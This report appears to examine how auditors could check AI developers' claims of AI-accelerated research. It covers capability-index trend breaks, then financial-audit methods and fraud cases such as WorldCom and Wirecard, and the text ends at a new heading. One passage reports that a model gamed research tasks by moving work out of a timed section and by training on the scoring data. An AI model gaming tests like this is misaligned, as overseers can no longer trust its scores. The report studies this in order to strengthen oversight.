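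In April 2026 Anthropic ran this test with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The larger ratio depends on a single model that came out two months after Opus 4.6. If the later line joins those two models, the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3 had the second model come out a month later with the same score. An auditor should therefore fix the breakpoint before looking at the scores, for example at the date when the developer says AI tools began to matter.

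Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and reported that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at release. But its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and it wrote that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method.

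Nine days later, in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a simpler comparison. It fitted one line through the eight models that had led its index up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the normal error. The earlier card had given a slope of 15.7 for what seem to be the same models, so small changes in data or fitting can apparently move the baseline by more than 10%.

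### Whether AI caused the Mythos jump

Anthropic uses the slope to rule out acceleration. If scores are not rising faster, AI is probably not speeding up progress much. A faster rise would need investigation to find its cause. Even the first inference can fail when other inputs change. In the worked example, training compute supplied 6.5 of the 14 points gained each year. If compute stopped growing while AI made algorithmic progress almost twice as fast, scores would still rise by 14 points a year.

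Anthropic's most direct evidence that AI did not cause the bend comes from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details are sensitive. Interviews also rely on memory, and in the METR trials, developers misjudged how much AI helped them. Dated records of who proposed and ran each experiment would be stronger evidence.

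Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different from it, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed. It also argued that the 4x productivity gain in its staff survey was too small to double progress, an estimate that Greenblatt disputes.

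Anthropic's remaining argument was that scores up to Mythos Preview reflect help from earlier models, so even if AI had caused the bend, the model under assessment would not be responsible. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks this has the implication backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. He calls this a minor or moderate problem. Anthropic is right about which models the data describe, but Greenblatt's point matters more for predicting the next year. An auditor checking a claim about the past year still needs the backward-looking measure.

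Model size is another possible cause. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If it also took five times the training compute of Opus 4.6, its compute was about 3.9 times the trend level, because the trend rises about 1.3-fold in two months. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute would add 5.9 points, or 5.0 to 7.9 across the range calculated above, which could explain the whole 5.8-point excess. But price is a poor guide to training compute, because a developer can also charge more when demand is high.

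AI assistance explains much less of the jump. According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers in February was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, a 2x labor acceleration makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Even if that speedup had begun with the release of Opus 4.5, it would have added about 1.6 points by the time of Mythos Preview.

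### The same model on the public index

Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote, but outsiders estimated it at about 161 on Epoch's index, roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while progress on hard math drives more of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding skill matters more for AI that improves AI.

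The two results are not independent because, as a commenter on Todd's post pointed out, the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores. The trend differed because Epoch AI's line also includes models from OpenAI and Google. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. Anthropic was about 4 points behind the best model, so part of its jump may have been catching up. A developer that learns from its rivals' published methods can improve faster for a while without any help from AI.

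The two indices may also use different scales. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 134.1 on Epoch's scale. If both indices put GPT-5 at 150, 20 points on Anthropic's scale equal about 16 on Epoch's, and the 5.8-point excess shrinks to about 4.6. The slope ratio would not change, because the stretch affects both slopes equally, which is a good reason to compare ratios rather than points across indices.

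### What later models added

A one-off jump in capability and a lasting acceleration look the same at first. After a one-off jump, the gap between later models and the old trend stays the same or shrinks, while an acceleration keeps widening it.

Results from the next models supported the one-off explanation. Thezvi took Opus 4.7's position on the trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. In May, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. These are weak tests of the trend, since none of the three was Anthropic's most capable model. The slope ratio counts only models that set a capability record, so a return to the old trend cannot lower the ratio until a new model sets one.

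Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model called Model 2. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that it scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress. He suspects that the figure is too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal research model many general skills. The model made a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. An index of general ability such as AECI can miss the kind of progress that speeds up research.

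Estimates of the speedup rose in the autumn. Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5x or more, though still short of a sustained doubling, and METR then estimated 1.9x. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If the old trend was about 14 points a year, a year at 1.9 times that pace puts Anthropic's models about 12.6 points above the trend, more than twice as far above it as Mythos Preview was. A single large training run in the spring cannot explain why the gap has widened, and METR had also ruled out faster growth in training compute.

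Anthropic then changed its position. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it treated the model as not having met the threshold, though with uncertainty. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic filed an amended share-sale prospectus stating that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research. In April, Anthropic had used the gap between past scores and future models as a reason not to worry about the bend. By November it was relying on the expected effect of future models, which is close to Greenblatt's argument.

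### A bend with another cause

The top score on Epoch AI's public index began rising faster in 2024, well before anyone had good evidence that AI was speeding up research. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two joined lines at each, and chose the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterward, 1.85 times as fast.

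Two lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. This held in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamplings, depending on the penalty. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not test a smooth curve against the two lines.

Epoch links the faster pace to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, but the dates match only roughly. OpenAI's o1-preview, the earliest reasoning model in Epoch's data, came out in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break. The mismatch may be a side effect of fitting two joined lines, which cannot show a jump. If the first reasoning models scored suddenly higher, the best fit would start the steeper line a few months early.

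Epoch's later study supports that explanation. It compared eight kinds of trend by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures, a pair of lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and math, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have focused their reinforcement learning.

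A new training method, developed by people, caused most of the acceleration in Epoch's index between early 2024 and late 2025. A developer could have claimed in late 2025 that AI had made its research 1.85 times as fast as in early 2024, and the claim would have matched the index. METR started its baseline in March 2024 to avoid counting this acceleration again, so its 1.9x figure is on top of the faster pace that reasoning models brought. Another new training method could still cause a similar acceleration, and an auditor would have to rule that out before crediting AI.

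### How uncertain training compute is

Developers have not published training compute for their closed 2026 models, and estimates for older models are imprecise. Epoch estimates that GPT-5's training used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range spans 10 points, which is more than eight months of progress on a trend of 14 points a year. For Claude Opus 4.5, Epoch says only that Anthropic very likely used more than 10^25 operations.

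Epoch's tables show how much the efficiency estimates depend on which models are compared. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4's score 15 months after GPT-4's release, using about a seventh of the compute. By that comparison, algorithms improved about 5x a year, or between 2.3x and 8.8x given Epoch's uncertainty about GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 3.4 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months after Claude's release, using about an eighth of the compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, this pair implies that algorithms improved about 60x a year.

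Neither figure is a reliable rate for the field. The two models in each pair came from different developers, and Moonshot used other models to generate training environments for Kimi K2, which the operation count may not include. But the range from roughly 2x to 60x changes the residual a lot. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and scores rise 14 points, the residual is about 5 points at the low end and 10 at the high end.

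The test for a bend avoids part of this problem. If training compute grows at a steady rate, it adds the same number of points every year and cannot change the slope. An auditor therefore does not need to know how many points it adds, only whether its growth rate changed. Developers could disclose whether it changed without revealing the compute behind any single model, for example by stating how much more compute each frontier model used than the one before.

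### How long a speedup takes to show

A speedup adds points above the old trend at a rate that depends on its size:

excess points = old trend × (speedup − 1) × years

An excess should count as meaningful only if it is at least as large as the error in one model's score. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0, so an excess below 5 points could come from that error alone. Not knowing whether the developer used three times as much training compute as the trend predicts adds almost 5 more points of uncertainty for the auditor. The table is based on a trend of 14 points a year and a constant speedup in overall progress that starts immediately.

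| Speedup | Excess points after one year | Time to 5 excess points | Time to 10 excess points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2.8 | 21 months | 43 months |
| 1.5x | 7 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 2x | 14 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3x | 28 | 2 months | 4 months |

The index can therefore test a claimed doubling within a few months, but testing a claim of 1.2x would take almost two years, and by then the developer's tools would have changed several times. A lower limit would give results sooner but would flag more developers who reported honestly.

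The same formula gives the time needed to catch a false report if the speedup minus one is replaced by the difference between the reported and true speedups. If a developer reports a 1.2x speedup when the true speedup is 2x, its scores would be 5 points above the prediction after about five months, and they would be 5 points below it in the same time if the two figures were swapped. If the reported speedup is 1.5x and the true one is 1.9x, the gap takes about 11 months to reach 5 points.

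Real speedups probably build up gradually. If the pace rises steadily from 1x to 2x over a year, the excess reaches 5 points after about ten months, instead of the four months it would take if the pace doubled immediately. A single line fitted to that year would have only 1.5 times the old slope, so the ratio would understate the year-end speedup. METR's 1.9x is also an average since October 2025, so the current pace may be higher.

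New methods also take time to reach a finished model, and outsiders get no new evidence between releases. If research takes six months to appear in a frontier model, even an immediate doubling would not add 5 points to the scores until about ten months later.

More data narrows the estimate only slowly. Epoch had 20 months of scores after its 2024 break and could still only place the ratio between 1.3 and 3.1. METR's interval after about a year, 1.5 to 2.8, would be compatible with claims of both 1.6x and 2.7x.

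### What the scores leave out

The largest gap is in unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment included three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic's scores rise 26.6 points a year, 1.9 times the old trend, and its public models trail its internal ones by three months, the public scores are almost 7 points below the internal ones. A developer could therefore hide a speedup just by delaying its releases.

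Release dates can also distort the trend. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would raise the model's excess over the old trend line from 5.8 points to about 7.4, unless earlier models had equally long delays before their announcements. An auditor should use the date when training finished or internal use began, and apply the same rule to every model.

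Benchmarks that are too easy hide differences between the strongest models. In the formula above, a model whose ability is 5 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 99.3% of the time, and one 6 units above does so 99.8% of the time. A test with 100 such questions could not separate the two models. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was very uncertain. An index without enough hard questions can miss an acceleration, or it can exaggerate one if a few new hard tests happen to suit the latest model.

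Developers can also push the scores up or down. They can raise a score by training for the tests in the index or by adding tests on which their latest model does well. Anthropic says it used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this choice has its own selection effect. Models can also inflate scores without anyone intending it. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks, the model moved work out of a timed section of code so that the code appeared to run faster. On another task, it trained its forecasting model on the data used for scoring. Anthropic says people checked every top-scoring attempt, but an outsider who saw only the final scores could not have found these cases.

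A developer that wants a lower score can test a model with less time to reason, or leave out its best configuration. An auditor can limit both by fixing the list of benchmarks in advance and having outsiders test every model that the developer's researchers use. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR used scores that Anthropic supplied for its unreleased models, so the 1.9x figure depends on Anthropic's own testing.

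## How financial auditors test whether figures fit together

Financial auditors also have to work with figures produced by the company they are auditing, as METR did with Anthropic's scores, and they have the most developed methods for testing them. In an analytical review, an auditor tests whether a reported figure fits an expectation built from other data. Auditors do this early in an audit to find likely errors, later to gather evidence about particular accounts, and at the end to check whether the financial statements make sense as a whole.

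Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 2305*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use ISA 520, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies such as Australia's AUASB publish their own versions of ISA 520.

### The steps, with a hotel as an example

The two standards have nearly the same steps. The auditor chooses a relationship that should hold, checks that the data behind it are reliable, calculates an expected figure and decides how large a difference to accept. If the reported figure differs by more than that, the auditor asks management why and then looks for evidence that the answer is true.

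Suppose a hotel with 200 rooms reports $9.6 million in room revenue for the year. The auditor samples several ordinary weeks. The laundry company's invoices suggest that guests occupied 75% of the rooms in those weeks, and old listings on booking sites give an average price of $160 a night. The hotel had 200 × 365 = 73,000 room-nights to sell, so the expected revenue is 73,000 × 0.75 × $160, or $8.76 million.

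The auditor decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to $250,000. The actual difference is $840,000, so the auditor asks the manager to explain it. The manager says that a summer festival filled the hotel for ten nights at $300 a room. Ten full nights at that price bring in $600,000, but the expectation already included $240,000 for them. The festival therefore explains at most $360,000, which leaves at least $480,000 unexplained. The auditor still has to confirm the festival's dates and prices, and then examine individual bookings to find the source of the rest.

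The tolerance also determines how accurate the data must be. Each percentage point of occupancy is worth about $117,000 a year, so an error of just over two points in the 75% estimate would use up the whole $250,000 tolerance. If the laundry invoices are only precise enough to show that occupancy was between 70% and 80%, the auditor needs better data or a different test.

### Recent revisions

ISA 520 currently lets auditors decide how large a difference to accept. A revision that the IAASB proposed in August 2026, summarized in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), would cap the difference at "performance materiality". Auditors set this amount below the smallest error that matters to readers of the accounts, so that several small errors cannot add up to a large one. Auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement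 and would have to investigate every difference above the cap. A related proposal would forbid them from designing tests that favor evidence supporting the company's account.

IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) sets a comment deadline of December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards. The standards would apply about 18 months after approval, so probably not before 2029.

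The American standard has changed much less. In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed replacing AS 2305, which it said had not changed significantly since 1989 (PCAOB, 2024). The proposal would bar auditors from building an expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on it, which the PCAOB calls "circular auditing". The November 2026 agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project to replace AS 2305, so the old text remains in force.

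The 2024 proposal would also have capped acceptable differences. The accounting firm EY (2024) objected that the cap was too restrictive when an auditor combines analytical review with other tests. The IAASB draft partly meets that objection, because looser comparisons that fail its definition of a substantive test could still contribute to the evidence alongside other work. Most cross-checks on AI research would have to be looser comparisons like these.

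### What makes an expectation strong

Finer data make errors easier to see. If the unexplained $480,000 at the hotel is spread over the year, it is about 5% of expected revenue, and a busy spring could hide it. If the hotel recorded all of it in December, when the auditor expects $744,000, the reported figure for that month is 65% too high. AS 2305 therefore favors monthly over annual amounts, and amounts for each location or line of business over company-wide totals.

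The relationship between the figures also has to be predictable. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives the example of interest expense, which auditors can calculate from a company's debt and the interest rate. A $100 million loan at 5% costs $5 million a year in interest because the contract fixes the rate. Under AS 2305, auditors should expect relationships to be less predictable in unstable conditions and where managers have discretion. For example, managers can delay advertising or repair a machine instead of replacing it, so last year's spending is a poor guide to this year's. Amounts that build up over a period also tend to be more predictable than amounts on a single date.

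Independent sources matter most when someone may have falsified the accounts. Suppose the hotel's manager entered fake bookings to raise revenue to $9.6 million. The hotel's own booking system would then show 82% occupancy, and an auditor who used that figure would expect revenue of $9.6 million and find no difference. The laundry company's invoices, however, would not include the fake guests. Under AS 2305, auditors consider whether the data came from outside the company, whether the people who supplied it were independent of those responsible for the audited amount, and whether anyone had audited the data before.

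Comparing a company's accounts with other data can also reveal omissions. An auditor cannot find an unrecorded sale by testing entries in the sales ledger, but can estimate total sales from production statistics or floor space and notice that the ledger total is too low. This is useful for detecting an understated research speedup, where the developer may not have counted some experiments or agent work.

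### How well these comparisons detect fraud

Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) compared companies that had committed accounting fraud with competitors that had not in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, the best-known study of outside comparisons. For each company, they measured the gap between financial performance, such as revenue growth, and growth in public nonfinancial measures, such as retail outlets, warehouse space and employees. If revenue grew 30% while staff and outlets grew 5%, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

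The gap was significantly larger at the fraud companies. It also remained a significant indicator of fraud in a model that included factors earlier research had linked to fraud. The comparison therefore adds information, but a difference between two groups does not show how reliably the comparison would identify a single fraudulent company. An honest company can sell more per employee after raising its prices or buying better machines.

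The result also suggests that the fraud companies did not adjust their staff and store counts to match their false revenue, since that would have closed the gap. Joseph Brazel told the Journal of Accountancy that people who falsify revenue "don't cover their tracks with the nonfinancial measures". In a 2012 follow-up, Brazel and colleagues noted that companies may find it hardest to falsify measures that others produce, such as independent customer satisfaction ratings. AI developers may be harder to catch this way because a developer that reports its compute split to an auditor knows why the auditor wants it, whereas the companies in the 2009 study probably did not expect anyone to compare their warehouses with their revenue.

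Brazel and Jones, in *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, compared the benchmarks that auditing standards suggest. Industry data, nonfinancial measures and cash flows all indicated fraud better than the company's prior-year balances or relationships within its own accounts. The best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. But the auditors they surveyed were less likely to use these stronger benchmarks.

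The accounting researcher Messod Beneish used only a company's own accounts to estimate the chance that it had manipulated them. His score starts at −4.84 and adds eight weighted measures. One rises when customers owe the company more relative to its sales, which can happen if it records sales that never took place. Another is the ratio of accruals to assets, where accruals are profits that have not yet arrived as cash. A company with no accruals and no change in its other measures since last year scores about −2.5, which corresponds to a 0.7% chance of manipulation. If the amount customers owed doubled relative to sales, the score would rise to about −1.6 and the chance to about 6%.

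Beneish tested the score on companies he had not used to build it. It missed 50% of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the innocent companies, according to CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals. Because most companies are innocent, false flags can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 companies manipulate their accounts, the score flags 50 of them and 713 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at a company but is far too weak to support an accusation.

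The cutoff depends on the cost of each type of error. To protect investors, Beneish estimated that manipulators' shares lose about 40% in the quarter when the public finds out, while innocent companies' shares earn about 2%, so missing a manipulator costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. In the example above, the score's 50 missed manipulators and 713 false alarms cost 50 × 20 + 713 = 1,713 units. That is only 14% less than the 2,000 units lost by an investor who ignores the score and misses all 100 manipulators. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* criticizes accounting research for putting far more weight on avoiding false alarms than on avoiding missed cases. According to the paper, several common measures of unusual accruals have few false alarms only because they miss more overstated earnings.

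Auditors of AI developers face the same choice. If the audit is meant to show whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold, missing an understatement could be much worse than opening an unnecessary investigation, so the auditor should accept more false alarms.

Auditors can also apply a good test badly. CPA Practice Advisor reports that in 2024 the PCAOB's chair described inspections that found some auditors had used imprecise expectations and some had set no threshold for acceptable differences. Without a threshold, an auditor can decide any result is close enough. Even when auditors follow every step, AS 2305 warns that analytical review alone is not well suited to detecting fraud, because managers who can override a company's controls can also change the figures the auditor is comparing.

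### Which conditions AI research data meet

Analytical review assumes that a relationship between figures will continue unless the auditor knows of a reason for it to change. At an AI developer, the claimed research speedup is itself such a reason, because agents that move from writing code to running whole experiments may change how much labor and compute each contribute to progress. There is also less history to compare against than at a hotel, which produces a new occupancy figure every night. METR's baseline for Anthropic covers only 19 months, and 17 models set a record on Epoch's index in the four years to December 2025.

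The uncertainty in the formula is larger than many of the errors an auditor would want to find. If staff records show a labor acceleration of 4x, Greenblatt's range of exponents gives an overall progress multiplier between 1.3x and 2.1x. A developer whose true figure was 2.1x could report 1.4x, which is below Anthropic's 2x threshold, and still fall inside that range. Under the IAASB draft, this comparison would be too imprecise to serve as a substantive test.

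The test may become circular if an auditor narrows the range by calculating the labor exponent from the developer's own results. Suppose a developer reports a progress multiplier of 1.5x and a labor acceleration of 3x. With algorithms counting for two thirds of progress, the 1.5x multiplier means that algorithmic progress is 1.75 times as fast, since (2/3 × 1.75) + 1/3 = 1.5. The labor exponent must then be about 0.51, because 3^0.51 is about 1.75. An auditor who repeats the calculation with 0.51 and 3x will always get 1.5x, whether or not the report is true. The exponent has to come from somewhere other than these results, such as the randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

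The figures behind a speedup claim are easier to test than the claim itself.

| Reported figure | Evidence the developer does not control | Is there a stable relationship to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Records of landlords, lenders, utilities and cloud companies | Yes, power use per chip |
| Research payroll | Tax payments | Yes, headcount times average pay |
| Internal inference | Cloud companies' bills, for the total only | Partly, since tokens per chip change with each model |
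| Scores of unreleased models | None, unless outsiders run the tests | No |
| Claimed speedup | None | No |

For example, suppose a developer reports 60,000 GB200 chips at a site whose computers can draw at most 100 megawatts. At full power, each chip and its share of the server need 1,833 watts, so the site could run only about 54,500 chips, even with no other equipment. The developer would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that some chips were not yet installed. The power needed per chip depends on the hardware and does not change when AI gets better at research.

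The developer's internal data are also very detailed, because its systems can record every job and token, but this detail helps an auditor check only the inputs. An auditor could compare agents' token use with chip use for each day of the year, but the developer may finish only a few models in that time, and each new score is uncertain by several points.

Comparison with other companies, the best benchmark in Brazel and Jones's study, can work only roughly for AI. If all the leading developers' scores start rising faster at once, as they did when reasoning models appeared in 2024, the cause is probably a shared method rather than one company's use of AI in its research. But there are few leading developers to compare. They also use similar AI tools, so a shared acceleration could come from AI too. And a developer that is really ahead of its rivals would look suspicious.

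Researchers could calculate the error rates of Beneish's score because they knew which companies had manipulated their accounts. No comparable list of misreported research speedups exists, so an auditor cannot yet know how often a cross-check would flag an honest developer. Suppose an auditor runs six independent cross-checks, each with the same false-alarm rate as Beneish's score. An honest developer would fail at least one of them 36% of the time, but two or more only about 6% of the time. Flagging only developers who fail two or more checks would work less well in practice than this calculation suggests, because several cross-checks use the same compute figures, and one wrong estimate could make those checks fail together.

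## Frauds that passed ratio checks, and frauds that outside data caught

Counting failed cross-checks works only if a dishonest developer's figures are inconsistent. People who know which figures an auditor compares can make them consistent. Senior finance staff at WorldCom, an American telephone company, did this from 1999 to 2002 while making more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written for the company's board after its bankruptcy, reconstructs the fraud.

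### How WorldCom kept its ratio at 42%

WorldCom's line costs were what it paid to carry calls and data, often over other companies' networks. They made up about half of its expenses, so managers and investors watched the ratio of line costs to revenue. WorldCom reported a ratio of about 42% quarter after quarter in 2001, but the true ratio was around 50%.

The size of the false entry follows from the ratio:

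amount to hide = (true ratio − target ratio) × revenue

In the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported line costs of $4.108 billion, or 42% of revenue, which implies revenue of about $9.8 billion. The true ratio was eight points higher, so the accountants had to hide about $780 million of line costs to report 42%, and they hid $771 million. Nine days before the earnings announcement, a senior manager wrote that his group could find no way to reach the target.

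Until the end of 2000, WorldCom's accountants used accruals, which are amounts a company sets aside in its accounts for bills it expects. If the bills turn out lower, the company can release the surplus, which reduces its reported costs. WorldCom improperly released about $3.3 billion, often without checking that there was any surplus. The only support on file for one $239 million release was a Post-it note with the amount written on it.

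When the accruals ran low, WorldCom recorded $3.5 billion of line costs over five quarters as equipment purchases. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it, so most of the expense disappeared from the current quarter. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, argued that the entries represented network capacity that WorldCom was paying for but not yet using. Beresford and colleagues rejected this, partly because the amounts far exceeded the unused capacity that managers had identified; the only consistent result of the entries was a 42% ratio.

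### Why the auditor saw nothing

Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, used a form of analytical review that compared each quarter's figures with those from the previous quarter and a year earlier. But the earlier figures came from the same people and were also false. When Andersen found no notable changes, it concluded that it needed to do no more work.

Beresford and colleagues thought the steady ratio should have worried Andersen. The telephone market was in a slump, prices were falling, and WorldCom had signed long leases at fixed rates for lines it did not need. Suppose a company pays $42 for lines for every $100 of revenue. If price cuts reduce the revenue to $90 and the leases still cost $42, the ratio rises from 42% to 47%. An auditor who considered the state of the industry would have expected the ratio to rise and asked why it had not.

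WorldCom also changed a benchmark that could have exposed the false entries. They pushed reported line costs so far below the 2001 budget that the board might have asked questions. In September 2001 the budget staff, acting on instructions, retroactively cut that year's line-cost budget by $2.7 billion.

The hidden costs inflated the company's reported capital spending. WorldCom reported $2.235 billion for the first quarter of 2001 but had spent only $1.691 billion. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, asked WorldCom's network planners why Nortel was not getting its fair share of the spending. An auditor could have compared the reported total with equipment makers' sales, which WorldCom did not control. Andersen instead tested whether projects had the proper approvals, but the false entries had never gone through the approval system.

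WorldCom also left a clue in its tax filings. On its 2000 return, it deducted $688 million of line costs that it had left out of the expenses it reported to investors. A company has a reason to report high costs to a tax office and low costs to shareholders, so comparing the two reports can be useful even though the company wrote both. An auditor can likewise compare an AI developer's statements to investors and to safety regulators, if both cover the same period and define the speedup the same way.

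Andersen also repeatedly asked for access to WorldCom's computerized ledger. Management refused, and Andersen did not complain to the board's audit committee. In the spring of 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors got access and quickly found the entries, which were enormous and mostly in round numbers. An employee in the operations group who was looking for something else found them in minutes. WorldCom announced the problem on June 25, less than four weeks after the internal auditors first heard of the entries.

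### HealthSouth's small entries and Wirecard's bank documents

CFO's *Keeping Secrets* (2005) reports that prosecutors accused executives of HealthSouth, an American chain of surgery and rehabilitation clinics, of recording as much as $2.7 billion of fake revenue over six years. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *HealthSouth Corporation and Richard M. Scrushy*, senior accounting staff met to "fix" any shortfall in earnings. They mostly reduced an account called "contractual adjustment", the estimated difference between a clinic's list prices and the lower amounts that insurers pay. Because the account was an estimate, they did not have to falsify invoices to change it.

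HealthSouth's accountants inflated revenue by understating the discounts they expected to give insurers, then invented assets to match. For example, if a clinic bills $100 million at list prices and expects insurers to pay $60 million, lowering the expected discount from $40 million to $35 million adds $5 million in revenue without any more patients. A former bookkeeper testified in 2003 that staff kept many of the false entries below $5,000 because the auditors examined only larger ones. Hiding $100 million this way takes more than 20,000 entries, and an auditor who sorted every entry by size might have noticed how many fell just under the limit. An AI developer could similarly split its agents' work into jobs too small for an auditor to sample.

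Insurers had better evidence from outside the company, because they knew what they had paid each clinic. The Los Angeles Times' *Company Raided on Fraud Charges* put the number of HealthSouth facilities at 1,700 and reported the SEC's claim that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Spread evenly to the third quarter of 2002, that is about $220,000 a year for each facility. Insurers' records for a sample of clinics could have revealed a gap of that size.

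Auditors can also ask a bank to confirm a customer's balance, and the reply is strong evidence if it really comes from the bank. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. In June 2020 it said that its auditor, EY, had found "spurious balance confirmations" (*Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing*, 2020). Two Philippine banks had told EY that they could not match the account numbers. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist (Accountancy Age, *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud*, 2020). Half of its stated revenue did not exist either (The Irish Times, *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents*, 2022).

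The problem predated the Philippine accounts. Fortune (2020) reports that Wirecard had said a Singapore bank, OCBC, handled the balances before 2019, but OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there. Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG spent months asking for original confirmations but received copies, scans and PDFs that had passed through intermediaries, according to Silicon Canals. The Irish Times reports that Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents for that audit, which concerned a €50 million payment, though he denied any part in the wider fraud.

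A Munich court later voided Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 because they materially overstated its assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether anyone had forged particular bank confirmations. Either way, a bank confirmation counts as outside evidence only if the bank sends it directly to the auditor. Similarly, if an AI developer forwards a PDF of its cloud bill, an auditor should treat the bill as the developer's own figure until the cloud company confirms it.

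### The dispute over Satyam's headcount

Staffing figures might be just as easy to falsify, but the best-known allegation that a company did so is unproven. B. Ramalinga Raju, founder of the Indian IT company Satyam, confessed in January 2009 to falsifying its accounts. The SEC later accused the company of using scores of false bank statements and creating over $1 billion in fictitious balances. The fraud ran from at least 2003 to September 2008, according to NYU's *Satyam Computer Services Limited*.

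Satyam said it had 53,000 employees. Business Standard's *Satyam has 13,000 ghost employees* reports that prosecutors told a court Raju had admitted there were only 40,000. His lawyer called this a lie. According to Business Standard's *Satyam's headcount figures could well be correct*, the new government-appointed board said the data supported the company's figure. NDTV reported that Satyam said the number was still subject to an audit.

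NDTV's *Satyam salary fraud a challenge for investigators* counted salary accounts as an outside check. One Indian bank had about 32,000, another had 2,000, and there were an estimated 15,000 overseas. The total of 49,000 is 4,000 below Satyam's claim and 9,000 above the prosecutors' figure. It is closer to the company's number, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because prosecutors suspected that someone was diverting the pay of invented employees, who would also have needed accounts. The SEC listed revenue, income, earnings per share and deposits as falsified, but not headcount. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies falsify staff numbers, but it shows why auditors should also check that employees exist, for example by interviewing a random sample.

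### The options that Madoff would have needed

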